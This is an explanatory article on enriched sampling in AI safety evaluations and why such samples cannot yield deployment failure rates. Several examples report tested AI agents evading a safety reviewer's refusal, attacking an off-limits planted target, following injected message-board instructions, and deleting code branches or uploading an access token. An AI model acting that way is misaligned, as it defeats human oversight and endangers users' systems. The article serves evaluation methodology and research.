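# Enriched sampling in AI safety evaluations: what it shows about the conditions of failure and why it cannot give failure rates

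## Failures, rates and the population a rate describes

In a safety evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI model a set of inputs, records what it does, and counts how often it does something undesirable. The inputs may be questions to a chatbot or whole tasks for an agent, which is a model that uses software tools over many steps. Sometimes the inputs resemble ordinary use, but often the evaluator has picked them because the model is likely to fail on them, or has gathered records in which it already failed. Such a collection is an enriched sample, meaning that failures, or situations likely to produce them, are more common in it than in ordinary use.

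An enriched sample can show which conditions are associated with failure. But it is a poor guide to how often the model fails in use, because the share of failures in the sample depends largely on how the evaluator selected it.

### The criterion and the unit

A failure is an output or action that meets a stated criterion for undesired behaviour, and the choice of criterion affects the failure rate. A grader, which can be a person, a model or a program, labels each output as a failure or not. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave models the same prompts repeatedly and counted every reply that the grader did not label safe and coherent as a failure. Gibberish therefore counted as a failure, as did harmful instructions. Counting only harmful instructions could give a lower rate for the same replies.

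The criterion also differs from the grader. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the criterion as what ought to count and the grader as a fallible means of applying it. They re-examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering many of these prompts would not violate the usage policies in question on any reasonable reading, but a model that answered them was scored as unsafe.

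A failure rate also depends on the unit counted. Suppose that in one month a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations with 250,000 users and gives ten million replies, or turns. Failures occur in 800 turns across 500 conversations, and 450 users meet at least one. The failure rate is then 0.008% of turns, 0.05% of conversations and 0.18% of users. All three figures are correct, but the largest is more than twenty times the smallest.

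Real failure rates also depend on whether replies or conversations are counted. In *TAF-MED* (2026), a test of how models answer people who say they intend to treat themselves, the grader marked 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies unsafe, or about 47% of all replies. But 71.6% of the 4,000 conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. *MedPRESS* (2026), a test of whether models give way to patients who press them over five turns, reports both the share of replies that are unsafe and the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply. When every conversation has T turns, the second share is at least as high as the first and at most T times as high.

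Where the per-conversation rate falls between those limits depends on how failures cluster. If the three replies in *TAF-MED* had failed independently, about 87% of conversations would have contained at least one unsafe reply. The actual figure is lower because failures tend to occur in the same conversations. Converting a per-turn rate into a per-conversation rate therefore requires knowing something about the clustering.

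The same arithmetic applies to things other than model failures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A reader who saw only one of these numbers would get a rather different idea of how common the problem is than a reader who saw only the other.

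Confusion over units can also spoil a comparison or hide the rate that matters. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a contest between two jailbreak methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method had 392 replies per prompt to choose from, and the second had one. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392, so the gap between the two figures is weak evidence that the first method is better. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a different case. The published report on Anthropic's model Claude 2 gives four flagged prompts out of 328, or 1.2%, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, and the report does not give the number of bad ones among the 1,640.

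### The target population and its base rate

The target population is the full set of uses that a claim covers, for example all conversations with a model in one month. The base rate is the share of units in that population that are failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) formalizes these ideas with the session as the unit. It uses a fixed distribution of the inputs the system will receive in use and a function that returns 1 if the output contains a failure and 0 otherwise. The base rate is then the probability that the function returns 1 for a session drawn from that distribution.

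To see why the population matters, we can divide the invented million conversations by a condition X, that the conversation is very long. X is a plausible choice because OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

| | Conversations | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With X | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% |
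| Without X | 900,000 | 300 | 0.033% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

The base rate of 0.05% is an average of the two rates, weighted by how common each kind of conversation is (0.1 × 0.2% + 0.9 × 0.033%). If the number of long conversations doubled to 200,000 per million, the base rate would rise to about 0.067%, even though the model had not changed. A base rate therefore depends on both the model and how people use it.

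*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or otherwise weaken the user's hold on their own judgement. It found some potential for this in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but very little in software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. The same model could therefore have very different base rates in a chatbot for programmers and in one for lonely people.

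Published base rates should therefore come with a description of the population they were measured on. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent rates, which researchers at OpenAI measured on real ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.4, graders flagged 110.2 of every 100,000 assistant turns for disallowed sexual content, 63.4 for harassment and 3.7 for self-harm content. The traffic came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and every conversation with an attached file. The researchers therefore claim only that the rates represent this filtered traffic. The invented 0.05%, or 50 in 100,000, is of the same order as the rates for sexual content and harassment, though it is a rate per conversation, not per turn.

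### Why evaluators enrich

The obvious way to estimate a base rate is to draw a representative sample, in which every unit of the target population had the same chance of inclusion, and count the failures. But when failures are rare, such a sample contains few of them. A representative sample of 1,000 conversations from the invented population contains half a failure on average, and about 61% of such samples contain none. Finding 100 failures to study would mean reading about 200,000 conversations.

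A sample with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p and the units are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n units is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence limit is the p at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report no complications, for series of more than 30 patients. Kaur applies the exact version to AI tests, where no harmful output in 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57%.

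In the invented population, where the true failure rate is 0.05%, a sample of 1,000 conversations with no failures gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate, six times the true value. Lowering the limit to 0.05% would require 6,000 conversations with no failures. A representative sample of that size would contain three failures on average, so it would contain none only about one time in twenty.

The rule also assumes that the evaluator would recognise a single failure on sight, which is a strong assumption when nobody has seen that kind of failure before. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 sampled turns for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed only that their procedure would catch a kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, the lowest rate they could promise to detect was 0.00286%, almost seven times the rate 3/n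 would give.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in a test can therefore still happen many times a day in deployment. Even a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to show a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million, as Williams and colleagues observe.

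A representative sample is even less useful for learning when a model fails. The representative thousand contains about 100 long conversations, with an average of 0.2 failures among them, which is too few to compare long conversations with short ones. Evaluators therefore enrich their samples by collecting known failures or over-sampling situations in which failure is likely. OpenAI did this for its mental-health tests, choosing examples that were highly likely to draw out undesired responses, and warned that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

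### What a sample can determine

That warning involves a distinction between two numbers that are easily confused. An estimate is computed from a sample, and it is supposed to approximate a number in the target population, which statisticians call the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drug trial in which 65% of the treated patients survived three years. That figure describes those patients. The claim that the drug works is about patients in general, and it needs an argument connecting the trial result to that wider population.

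Whether such an argument exists depends on the design. Statisticians call a quantity identified when unlimited data from the given design, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. If the grader is accurate, a representative sample identifies the base rate, because the share of failures in the sample approaches the share in the population as the sample grows. Suppose instead that an evaluator samples only conversations without X. Unlimited data would determine their 0.033% failure rate exactly but would include none of the 100,000 long conversations, and anywhere from none to all of those could be failures. The base rate is therefore not identified, since it could lie anywhere between 0.03% and 10.03%.

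An evaluator could bound the base rate by assuming, for instance, that long conversations fail no more often than others. The base rate then could not exceed 0.033%. That assumption is false in the invented population, but the evaluator's data would not reveal this. Kaur makes the general point about tests that find no harmful outputs. Such a result bounds the failure rate on the distribution of test prompts, but it places no upper limit on the rate in deployment without an assumption linking that distribution to deployment. The model might fail only on inputs that users send often but the test rarely includes.

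An estimate can be wrong in two ways, and more data reduces only one of them, sampling error, which comes from chance in which units are drawn. Its usual measure is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), the typical distance between the estimate and the rate it would approach with more data. For a representative sample of 1,000 conversations from the invented population, the standard error is 0.07 percentage points, which is more than the base rate. For 100,000 conversations it is 0.007 points. A hundredfold increase in data cuts the error tenfold, provided the new units are independent of the old ones. Safety prompts often come in families of paraphrases, and Kaur calculates that if each family has 25 members whose results have even a modest correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

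Selection bias is error caused by how units were chosen for the sample. Suppose the evaluator draws half the sample from the long conversations, which fail at a rate of 0.2%, and half from the rest, which fail at a rate of 0.033%. As the sample grows, the share of failures approaches the plain average of the two rates, 0.117%, which is more than twice the base rate. With 1,000 conversations, the sampling error would be large enough to hide this bias. With 100,000, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.10% to 0.14% and exclude the true rate. A confidence interval reported with an enriched failure rate covers only sampling error, so collecting more data in the same way narrows the interval without reducing the bias.

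Medical researchers faced the same problem with rare diseases. Following thousands of healthy people until a few fall ill is slow and expensive, so epidemiologists turned to the case-control study, in which the investigator gathers people who have the disease and a comparison group who do not, and asks how many in each group had some earlier exposure. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill used this design in 1950 to link smoking with lung cancer. The comparison yields an odds ratio, which measures how strongly exposure and disease are associated, but the investigator chooses the proportion of sick people in the study. Drug regulators are similarly careful about frequencies. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, they want companies to apply the 3/n rule to some side effects that are discovered only after a drug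 goes on sale, and advise against calculating frequencies from voluntary reports.

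## How evaluators enrich a sample with failures

AI evaluators enrich samples in several ways, including case-control studies. These designs differ in what determines the sampling probability, the chance that a given unit of the target population enters the sample. That probability may depend on whether the unit was a failure, the situation it came from, how an earlier model handled the same prompt, a prediction of risk, or the results of earlier tests.

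Suppose an evaluator wants 1,000 of the million conversations in the invented example. A representative sample would give each conversation a 0.1% chance of inclusion. The evaluator could instead take all 500 failures and a random 500 of the other 999,500 conversations, or draw 500 very long conversations (condition X) and 500 others. The table gives the chance of inclusion under each plan.

| Conversations | Number | Representative | Selected by outcome | Selected by length |
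|---|---|---|---|---|
| With X, failed | 200 | 0.1% | 100% | 0.5% |
| With X, did not fail | 99,800 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Without X, failed | 300 | 0.1% | 100% | 0.056% |
| Without X, did not fail | 899,700 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.056% |
| Average failures in the sample | | 0.5 | 500 | 1.2 |

When evaluators select conversations by outcome, half the sample consists of failures. Selecting by length raises the average number of failures in a sample only from 0.5 to 1.2, because even very long conversations seldom fail. Evaluators who select by situation therefore tend to choose situations much riskier than a long conversation.

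An evaluator who knows the sampling probabilities can correct for them. Some evaluators know these probabilities, and others could reconstruct them from records. But many test prompts have no sampling probability, because someone wrote them rather than drawing them from a population.

### Selecting on the unit's own outcome

In outcome-based selection, evaluators choose cases by whether they were failures, typically taking every known failure and adding a sample of non-failures. Anthropic did something close to this when it tested the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, classifiers decide whether the agent may take an action, so the user need not approve each one. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), Anthropic ran the classifiers on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped and on 10,000 tool calls from ordinary traffic. The classifiers missed 17% of the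 oversteps and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the ordinary calls. Neither percentage depends on the ratio of 52 to 10,000, which Anthropic could have changed by adding more ordinary calls.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes another test on known failures. The test used a monitor that rates misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. OpenAI ran the monitor on 21 real internal transcripts that staff had rated 3. In a simulation based on internal traffic, the monitor gave a 3 to only 0.01% of cases. At that rate, a random sample would need about 210,000 cases to contain 21 such cases.

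The sampling probabilities in the table are correct only if someone has found all 500 failures, but real evaluators have only the failures that someone noticed. If reviewers had found 200 of the 500, the average chance of inclusion for a failure would have been 40%, but the reviewers would not know this because they would not know the total. The chance of inclusion for a non-failure is easier to calculate because it depends only on the number drawn and the number available.

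Some evaluators create the failures themselves. *TrajAD* (2026) introduces *TrajBench*, a dataset of 63,484 agent runs, half normal and half anomalous. Its builders started with normal runs, used a program to make an anomalous version of each, and kept the 31,742 pairs for which this worked. The anomalous runs have no sampling probability because they were made rather than sampled, and the 50% failure share is purely a design choice.

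### Selecting a risky regime

A regime is a class of situations defined before the outcome is known, such as long conversations or tasks with conflicting goals. In regime-based selection, the evaluator over-samples chosen regimes without looking at whether the model failed.

In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers about urgent safety issues, health, identity and relationships. They started from 106 scenarios and varied the teenager's responses to produce 983 versions. When the chatbots had no special instructions about teenage users, pushback from the teenager raised failures involving diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points in more than 80% of the chatbots. The researchers could isolate the effect of pushback because they controlled everything the teenager said. But they did not draw the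 106 scenarios from a log of teenagers' conversations, so the scenarios have no sampling probabilities.

An evaluator can also start every test in a situation that might be uncommon in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with Auto-review, a second model that can block risky commands from a coding agent. Each run begins just after Auto-review has refused a request. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. Because every run starts with a refusal, the 5% does not depend on how often tasks lead to one in ordinary use.

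Another test in the same card used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. OpenAI chose them so that legitimate attempts would keep failing, which made the temptation to cheat about as strong as it could be on this benchmark. OpenAI also planted a second, off-limits target in the surrounding test infrastructure. Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs.

When evaluators instead draw real conversations from each regime, they can calculate the sampling probabilities as long as they record how many conversations each regime contained. In the invented example, the probabilities are 500 out of 100,000 for long conversations and 500 out of 900,000 for the others.

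### Selecting on an earlier model's failures

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks use prompts on which earlier models did badly. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced them because models had nearly mastered the previous set of disallowed requests. ChatGPT agent had a perfect score in six of that set's eight categories, which left little room to show improvement. The new set is deliberately harder and contains multi-turn conversations based on real use.

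According to more recent cards, OpenAI built these tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Williams and colleagues describe the cases as production prompts that had previously induced misbehaviour. OpenAI gives these prompts to the model under test and checks whether its responses break the safety policies.

Choosing prompts that other models failed differs from selecting on the new model's own outcomes, because the new model has not yet answered them and might pass every test. In practice, it fails more often than in ordinary use because models tend to fail on the same prompts. However, the set is unlikely to include prompts that only the new model would get wrong.

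OpenAI also tests factual accuracy on conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing errors. It records whether the new model makes any factual error and, separately, whether it repeats the flagged one. A conversation enters this set only if a user noticed an apparent error and reported it, so errors that users can easily recognise are likely to be over-represented.

Because these prompts come from real conversations, each one had some chance of selection. OpenAI could in principle work out that chance from records of how many conversations it screened, how many it judged to be failures, and how many of those it kept. The system cards' benchmark descriptions do not give these numbers. For the flagged conversations, OpenAI would also need to estimate how often users report the errors they encounter.

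### Selecting on predicted risk

An evaluator can also predict which prompts are risky and concentrate on those. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench to two small models and collected five replies to each prompt. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave five acceptable replies to 4,923 of the prompts. The researchers call these prompts unresolved, because five acceptable replies don't rule out a failure in later replies.

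They then trained a classifier to predict failures from the wording and meaning of a prompt. They scored each prompt with a version trained only on prompts with other intents, so that the score could not draw on known results for the same intent. They then collected 150 new replies to every prompt. The new replies included at least one failure for 790 of the unresolved prompts (16.0%), compared with 201 of the 493 in the highest-scoring tenth (40.8%).

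The second rate is 2.54 times the first. This ratio is the enrichment factor, the failure rate in the enriched sample divided by the base rate, with the unresolved prompts treated as the population. The factor for the other model, Gemma 3n E4B, was 1.87. A much simpler method, ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed, did almost as well for Qwen, with a factor of 2.40.

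The 40.8% is the share of prompts that failed at least once in 150 replies, not the share of replies that were unsafe. Across all the AIRBench prompts, only 7.54% of Qwen's replies were unsafe. AIRBench is itself a collection of risky requests, organised by risk categories taken from policies and regulations, so even the 16.0% describes an already enriched population.

The sampling probabilities are known here, but they are 1 for every prompt in the top tenth and 0 for every other unresolved prompt. The other nine-tenths contained 589 of Qwen's 790 hidden failures. Broadwater and Broadwater could count these failures only because they had tested every prompt in depth. An evaluator who had tested only the top tenth would have had no data on the rest, and no correction could have supplied it.

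A better design for estimating rates would give every prompt some chance of inclusion, with a greater chance for higher-scoring prompts. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar method for failures too rare to appear in a simulated deployment. They would skew the sample towards cases where misbehaviour is likely, then correct for the skew.

### Searching adaptively

In red teaming, testers try to make a model fail and use the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates this process to find questions that a model answers incorrectly. It formally describes the next test as a draw from a distribution π(· | H), where H is the full history of tests and results.

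The search starts with questions from an existing benchmark and grows a tree in which each new question descends from an old one. To decide which branch to extend, the program gives each candidate question v, descended from a question u, the score

E(v)/N(v) + β√(ln N(u)/N(v)).

N is the number of times the program has extended the tree through a question, and E is the number of those attempts that produced a wrong answer. The first term favours branches that have yielded many failures, and the second favours branches that the program has hardly explored. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms. A language model then writes a new question, either a small variation on the old one or one on a different topic, and uses tools such as web search to establish the correct answer.

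Starting from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this procedure produced error rates of 65% for GPT-4o-mini and 47% for Grok-4.1-fast. These rates depend on both the models and how well the search worked. Each model's mistakes guided its search, so the two models answered different sets of questions.

People can also search adaptively. To draw out bad behaviour, OpenAI repeatedly revised a test in which an agent comes across a message board containing improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. An earlier draft of the test might well have given a lower figure.

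Generated questions have no sampling probability in any population of users because they are newly written, not because they are adapted to earlier results. A program that chose adaptively from a fixed pool of real conversations could record its probability of picking each one. Active testing methods, which Broadwater and Broadwater review, choose items unevenly from a pool to estimate a model's overall performance with fewer tests.

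### Benchmarks that combine designs

Many evaluations enrich their samples in more than one way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them from a support group. It excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The resulting 391,562 messages came from users selected by outcome.

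In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) then turned these logs into a benchmark. They looked for stretches of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot displayed one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, and kept up to 50 stretches for each behaviour. A model under test reads the real conversation up to a given user message and writes the next reply. The users were selected based on their own outcomes, and the conversations were selected based on the original chatbot's behaviour rather than that of the model under test.

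GPT-4o, the earlier model, wrote about 64% of the original replies. The rate of delusion-related behaviour was 86.2% in the original transcripts, but 50.3% when GPT-4o answered the same messages again. The researchers expected a drop because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next. They had deliberately picked harmful conversations, so the sample favoured replies that had turned out badly.

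OpenAI's tests of conversations about mental health enrich the sample in three ways. They cover a risky topic, focus on cases that OpenAI's existing models handled poorly, and use a simulated user that adapts to each reply. *OpenClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent behaviour, uses a pool of 300 runs, with equal numbers from three risk groups. It includes only runs in which the agent completed its task, because its purpose is to study bad conduct that a successful result might hide. The pool therefore leaves out any bad conduct in runs that failed.

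### Incident reports and user complaints

Incident databases and user complaints are also enriched samples, since people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong. They give the number of reported failures but not the number of uses in which a failure could have occurred. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents, including one in which an agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and another in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Such a log can alert developers to a type of failure, but they can infer little about the failure rate from the number of entries.

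Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use AI systems, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report it. In the simplest case,

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported.

If users report 2% of failures, the million conversations in the invented example produce 10 reports (1,000,000 × 0.05% × 2%). If use doubles the next month and news coverage doubles the share of failures reported, there will be 40 reports, even though the failure rate is still 0.05%.

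Even the numerator can be hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports, for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Because a single entry can cover many cases, the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Three of the 12 were reports of safety tests, so the database had recorded the results of deliberate enrichment as incidents. News-based databases are also more likely to include sudden, dramatic events reported in English than slow or diffuse harms.

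The denominator for a rate has to come from outside the database. Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating use and harm separately, from company disclosures, surveys or other sources, and treating the database count as a lower limit on harm. They recommend giving no estimate if experts' plausible range for either quantity spans more than a factor of 100.

### Enrichment in clinical trials

Medical researchers also enrich clinical trials and have official guidance on how to do it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines enrichment as using patient characteristics, before the trial begins, to select people in whom a drug's effect will be easier to detect. One form, prognostic enrichment, recruits patients who are likely to have the outcome that the drug should prevent. AI evaluators do something similar when they choose a risky regime or select on predicted risk.

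The FDA's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) gives the example of a drug that halves mortality. It might reduce deaths from 10% to 5% among high-risk patients, and from 1% to 0.5% among low-risk patients. The relative effect is the same, but the high-risk trial can be much smaller. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level needs about 430 high-risk patients in each group, or about 4,700 low-risk patients. The 10% death rate in the high-risk trial is not an estimate of mortality among patients in general.

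Another form, predictive enrichment, recruits patients who are likely to respond to the drug, for instance because they responded to a similar one. This is closer to testing a model on prompts that its predecessors failed. The FDA warns that an unselected patient may respond substantially less than the average participant in such a trial. It also warns that patients whose symptoms happen to be unusually bad at screening tend to improve without treatment, which is called regression to the mean. Regression to the mean probably explains part of the drop in GPT-4o's score when it answered the *DelusionEval* messages again.

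Trials may also change their selection rules as results come in, for example by recruiting fewer patients from a group that is not responding. The FDA wants investigators to plan such changes in advance and account for them in the analysis. It also expects them to describe the selection in detail in the trial report. If only half of the patients screened qualified, investigators should report that and consider what it implies for the response rate in the wider population. Builders of an AI benchmark could similarly publish how many conversations they screened and how many they kept.

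## Why an enriched sample does not reveal the base rate

Records of how many conversations an evaluator screened and kept matter because the sample itself does not contain them. Without such records, or some other outside information, the share of failures in an enriched sample is compatible with almost any base rate. For a sample selected by outcome, the argument is as follows:

1. The share of failures in the sample depends on the base rate and on the sampling probabilities of failures and non-failures.
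2. Whatever the base rate, some pair of sampling probabilities would produce the observed share.
3. The rest of the sample shows what the failures are like and what the non-failures are like, and neither depends on how common failures are in the population.
4. The sample alone therefore rules out no base rate strictly between 0 and 1.

### The failure rate under outcome-based selection

Let p be the base rate, a the sampling probability of a failure and b the sampling probability of a non-failure. A population of N conversations contains Np failures, of which aNp enter the sample on average, and N(1 − p) non-failures, of which bN(1 − p) enter. N cancels, so the sample's failure rate is

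ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

When a and b are equal, the formula reduces to p, which is why a representative sample works. Otherwise the relationship is simpler in terms of odds, which are failures divided by non-failures:

odds in the sample = (a/b) × odds in the population.

The sample gives the product on the right-hand side but neither of its factors. A sample failure rate of 50%, which means odds of 1, could come from a base rate of 50% if failures and non-failures were equally likely to enter the sample, from a base rate of 5% if failures were 19 times as likely to enter, or from a base rate of 0.05% if they were 1,999 times as likely. With the right ratio a/b, any base rate strictly between 0 and 1 can produce any sample rate strictly between 0 and 1.

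Medical researchers use this fact to choose the share of patients in a study. Bonnet (2016), in *Heritability estimation of diseases in case-control studies*, considers a study that includes every patient with a disease, so a = 1. To make patients a share q of the study, the investigator sets b to p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p)). In the invented population, a share of 50% requires 500 of the 999,500 non-failures, and a share of 10% requires 4,500. Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010), in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling*, state the general result. When inclusion depends on the outcome, the data are informative only about how common the outcome is among sampled units, so they do not identify its frequency in the population.

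### Two populations with the same sample

In the sample of all 500 failures and 500 random non-failures from the invented population, the failure rate is 50%, a thousand times the base rate, because the evaluator decided to draw equal numbers of each. The sample's failure rate under a given condition is also misleading. About 250 of the sampled conversations are very long (condition X), and 200 of those are failures, so the failure rate for very long conversations is 80% in the sample, compared with 0.2% in the population.

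Another population of a million conversations has a base rate of 5%. The evaluator draws 500 failures and 500 non-failures at random from this one too.

| | 0.05% population | 5% population |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with X | 200 | 20,000 |
| Failures without X | 300 | 30,000 |
| Non-failures with X | 99,800 | 95,000 |
| Non-failures without X | 899,700 | 855,000 |
| Sampled failures, with X / without X | 200 / 300 | 200 / 300 |
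| Sampled non-failures, with X / without X | 50 / 450 | 50 / 450 |

The two populations give the same expected sample, although one model fails a hundred times as often as the other. (The exact figure for sampled non-failures with X is 49.9 in the 0.05% population. Changing the 95,000 to 94,857 would remove the difference.) The odds ratio, which is 6 in both populations, can be estimated from the sample, but the sample provides no evidence for a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 5%.

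A larger enriched sample would not reveal the base rate. If both populations were a thousand times larger and the evaluator drew half a million conversations of each kind, X would still appear in about 40% of the failures and 10% of the non-failures, whichever population they came from. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the formal version of this point to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 distinguished errors caused by finite samples from difficulties that would remain even if a researcher knew the distribution of the observations exactly.

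A more elaborate statistical model does not solve the problem either. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, expresses the logarithm of the odds of failure as an intercept plus a term for each condition. Outcome-based selection multiplies all the odds by a/b, which adds ln(a/b) to the intercept and leaves the other terms unchanged. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that logistic regression on case-control data can therefore recover every coefficient except the intercept, which sets the overall level of failure. For conversations without X, the odds of failure are 300 to 450 in the sample, 300 to 899,700 in the 0.05% population and 30,000 to 855,000 in the 5% population.

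An evaluator can still work out what the sample would imply for each possible base rate. Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies*, do this for case-control data, asking the user to supply a range for the population rate. A user who knows nothing can enter a range from just above 0 to just below 1. In the example, Bayes' rule gives the failure rate of long conversations as

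0.4p / (0.4p + 0.1(1 − p)),

which is 0.2% if p is 0.05% and about 17% if p is 5%. The statistician Jerome Cornfield published a simpler version for rare diseases in 1951, according to the historical review *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015). He multiplied the prevalence of the disease by the ratio of exposure among patients to exposure among controls, here 0.4/0.1. The prevalence is an input to his formula, so the investigator has to know it already.

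The population with a 5% failure rate is a realistic worry because many failures may go unreported. If users report 500 failures and no others occurred, the base rate is 0.05%. If those 500 are only one in a hundred of the failures that occurred, and are otherwise typical, the base rate is 5%.

Other records could separate the two cases. A count of long conversations in the full log would help, because the 5% population contains 115,000 and the 0.05% population contains 100,000. A record of how the evaluator found the non-failures would also help. An evaluator who checked random unreported conversations until they found 500 non-failures would discard about 26 failures in the 5% population and usually none in the 0.05% population. But the finished sample includes neither the count nor the discarded conversations.

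### The missing weights under regime-based selection

When an evaluator selects by regime and draws conversations at random within each one, the failure rate of each tested regime is identified. What the evaluation does not supply is how common the regimes are in use. If regime i makes up a share wᵢ of the target population and fails at a rate fᵢ, the base rate is

p = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ.

The evaluation estimates the f's, but the w's depend on the users. Software engineers call the full set of weights an operational profile. Zhao (2026) applies the term to language models in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) represents the profile as a list of probabilities, one for each part of the input space, which can be combined with estimates of the failure probability.

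The weights can greatly change the estimated error rate. In one evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another, and its estimated reliability changed substantially when the researchers altered only the assumed mix of the two. A simple weighted average gives an error rate of about 13% if nine in ten questions resemble the easier test and about 41% if nine in ten resemble the harder one.

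Counting the distinct failures that testers find cannot replace the weights. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused trouble, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

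Attack success rates in red teaming do not reveal the base rate either. Chouldechova and colleagues treat such a rate as an estimate of a quantity that depends on a threat model, which specifies a distribution over attacks. The testers choose that distribution, so their results do not show how often real users make the same requests.

### Bounds when some regimes are untested

Suppose an evaluator tests only one regime, with share w and failure rate f. The remaining 1 − w of the population could contain no failures or nothing but failures. The base rate therefore lies between

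wf and wf + 1 − w.

If the evaluator tests only the long conversations in the invented population, w is 10% and f is 0.2%, so the base rate is somewhere between 0.02% and 90.02%. The lower limit is informative, since it means at least 200 failures per million conversations, but the upper limit is too high to be of much use.

Economists derive the same bounds for missing data. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know how likely homeless people are to have a home six months later, but loses contact with some of them. Without further assumptions, the researcher cannot infer the outcomes of the people who left the study from those of the people who stayed. Manski shows that the width of the bounds then equals the share of missing outcomes, which for the evaluator is 1 − w.

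Treating the tested rate as the base rate means assuming that untested regimes fail at the same rate as the tested one. This corresponds to assuming that missing data are "missing at random", which Manski considers rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. The assumption is particularly odd for an enriched evaluation, because the evaluator chose the tested regime believing that it differed from the others.

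The statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of survey non-response in 1954, but later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful. The same objection applies to bounds this wide. It is reasonable to doubt that 90% of ordinary conversations fail, but that doubt comes from experience of ordinary conversations, not from the test. Manski accepts that extra assumptions can narrow the bounds, but asks researchers to state them, because a conclusion becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger.

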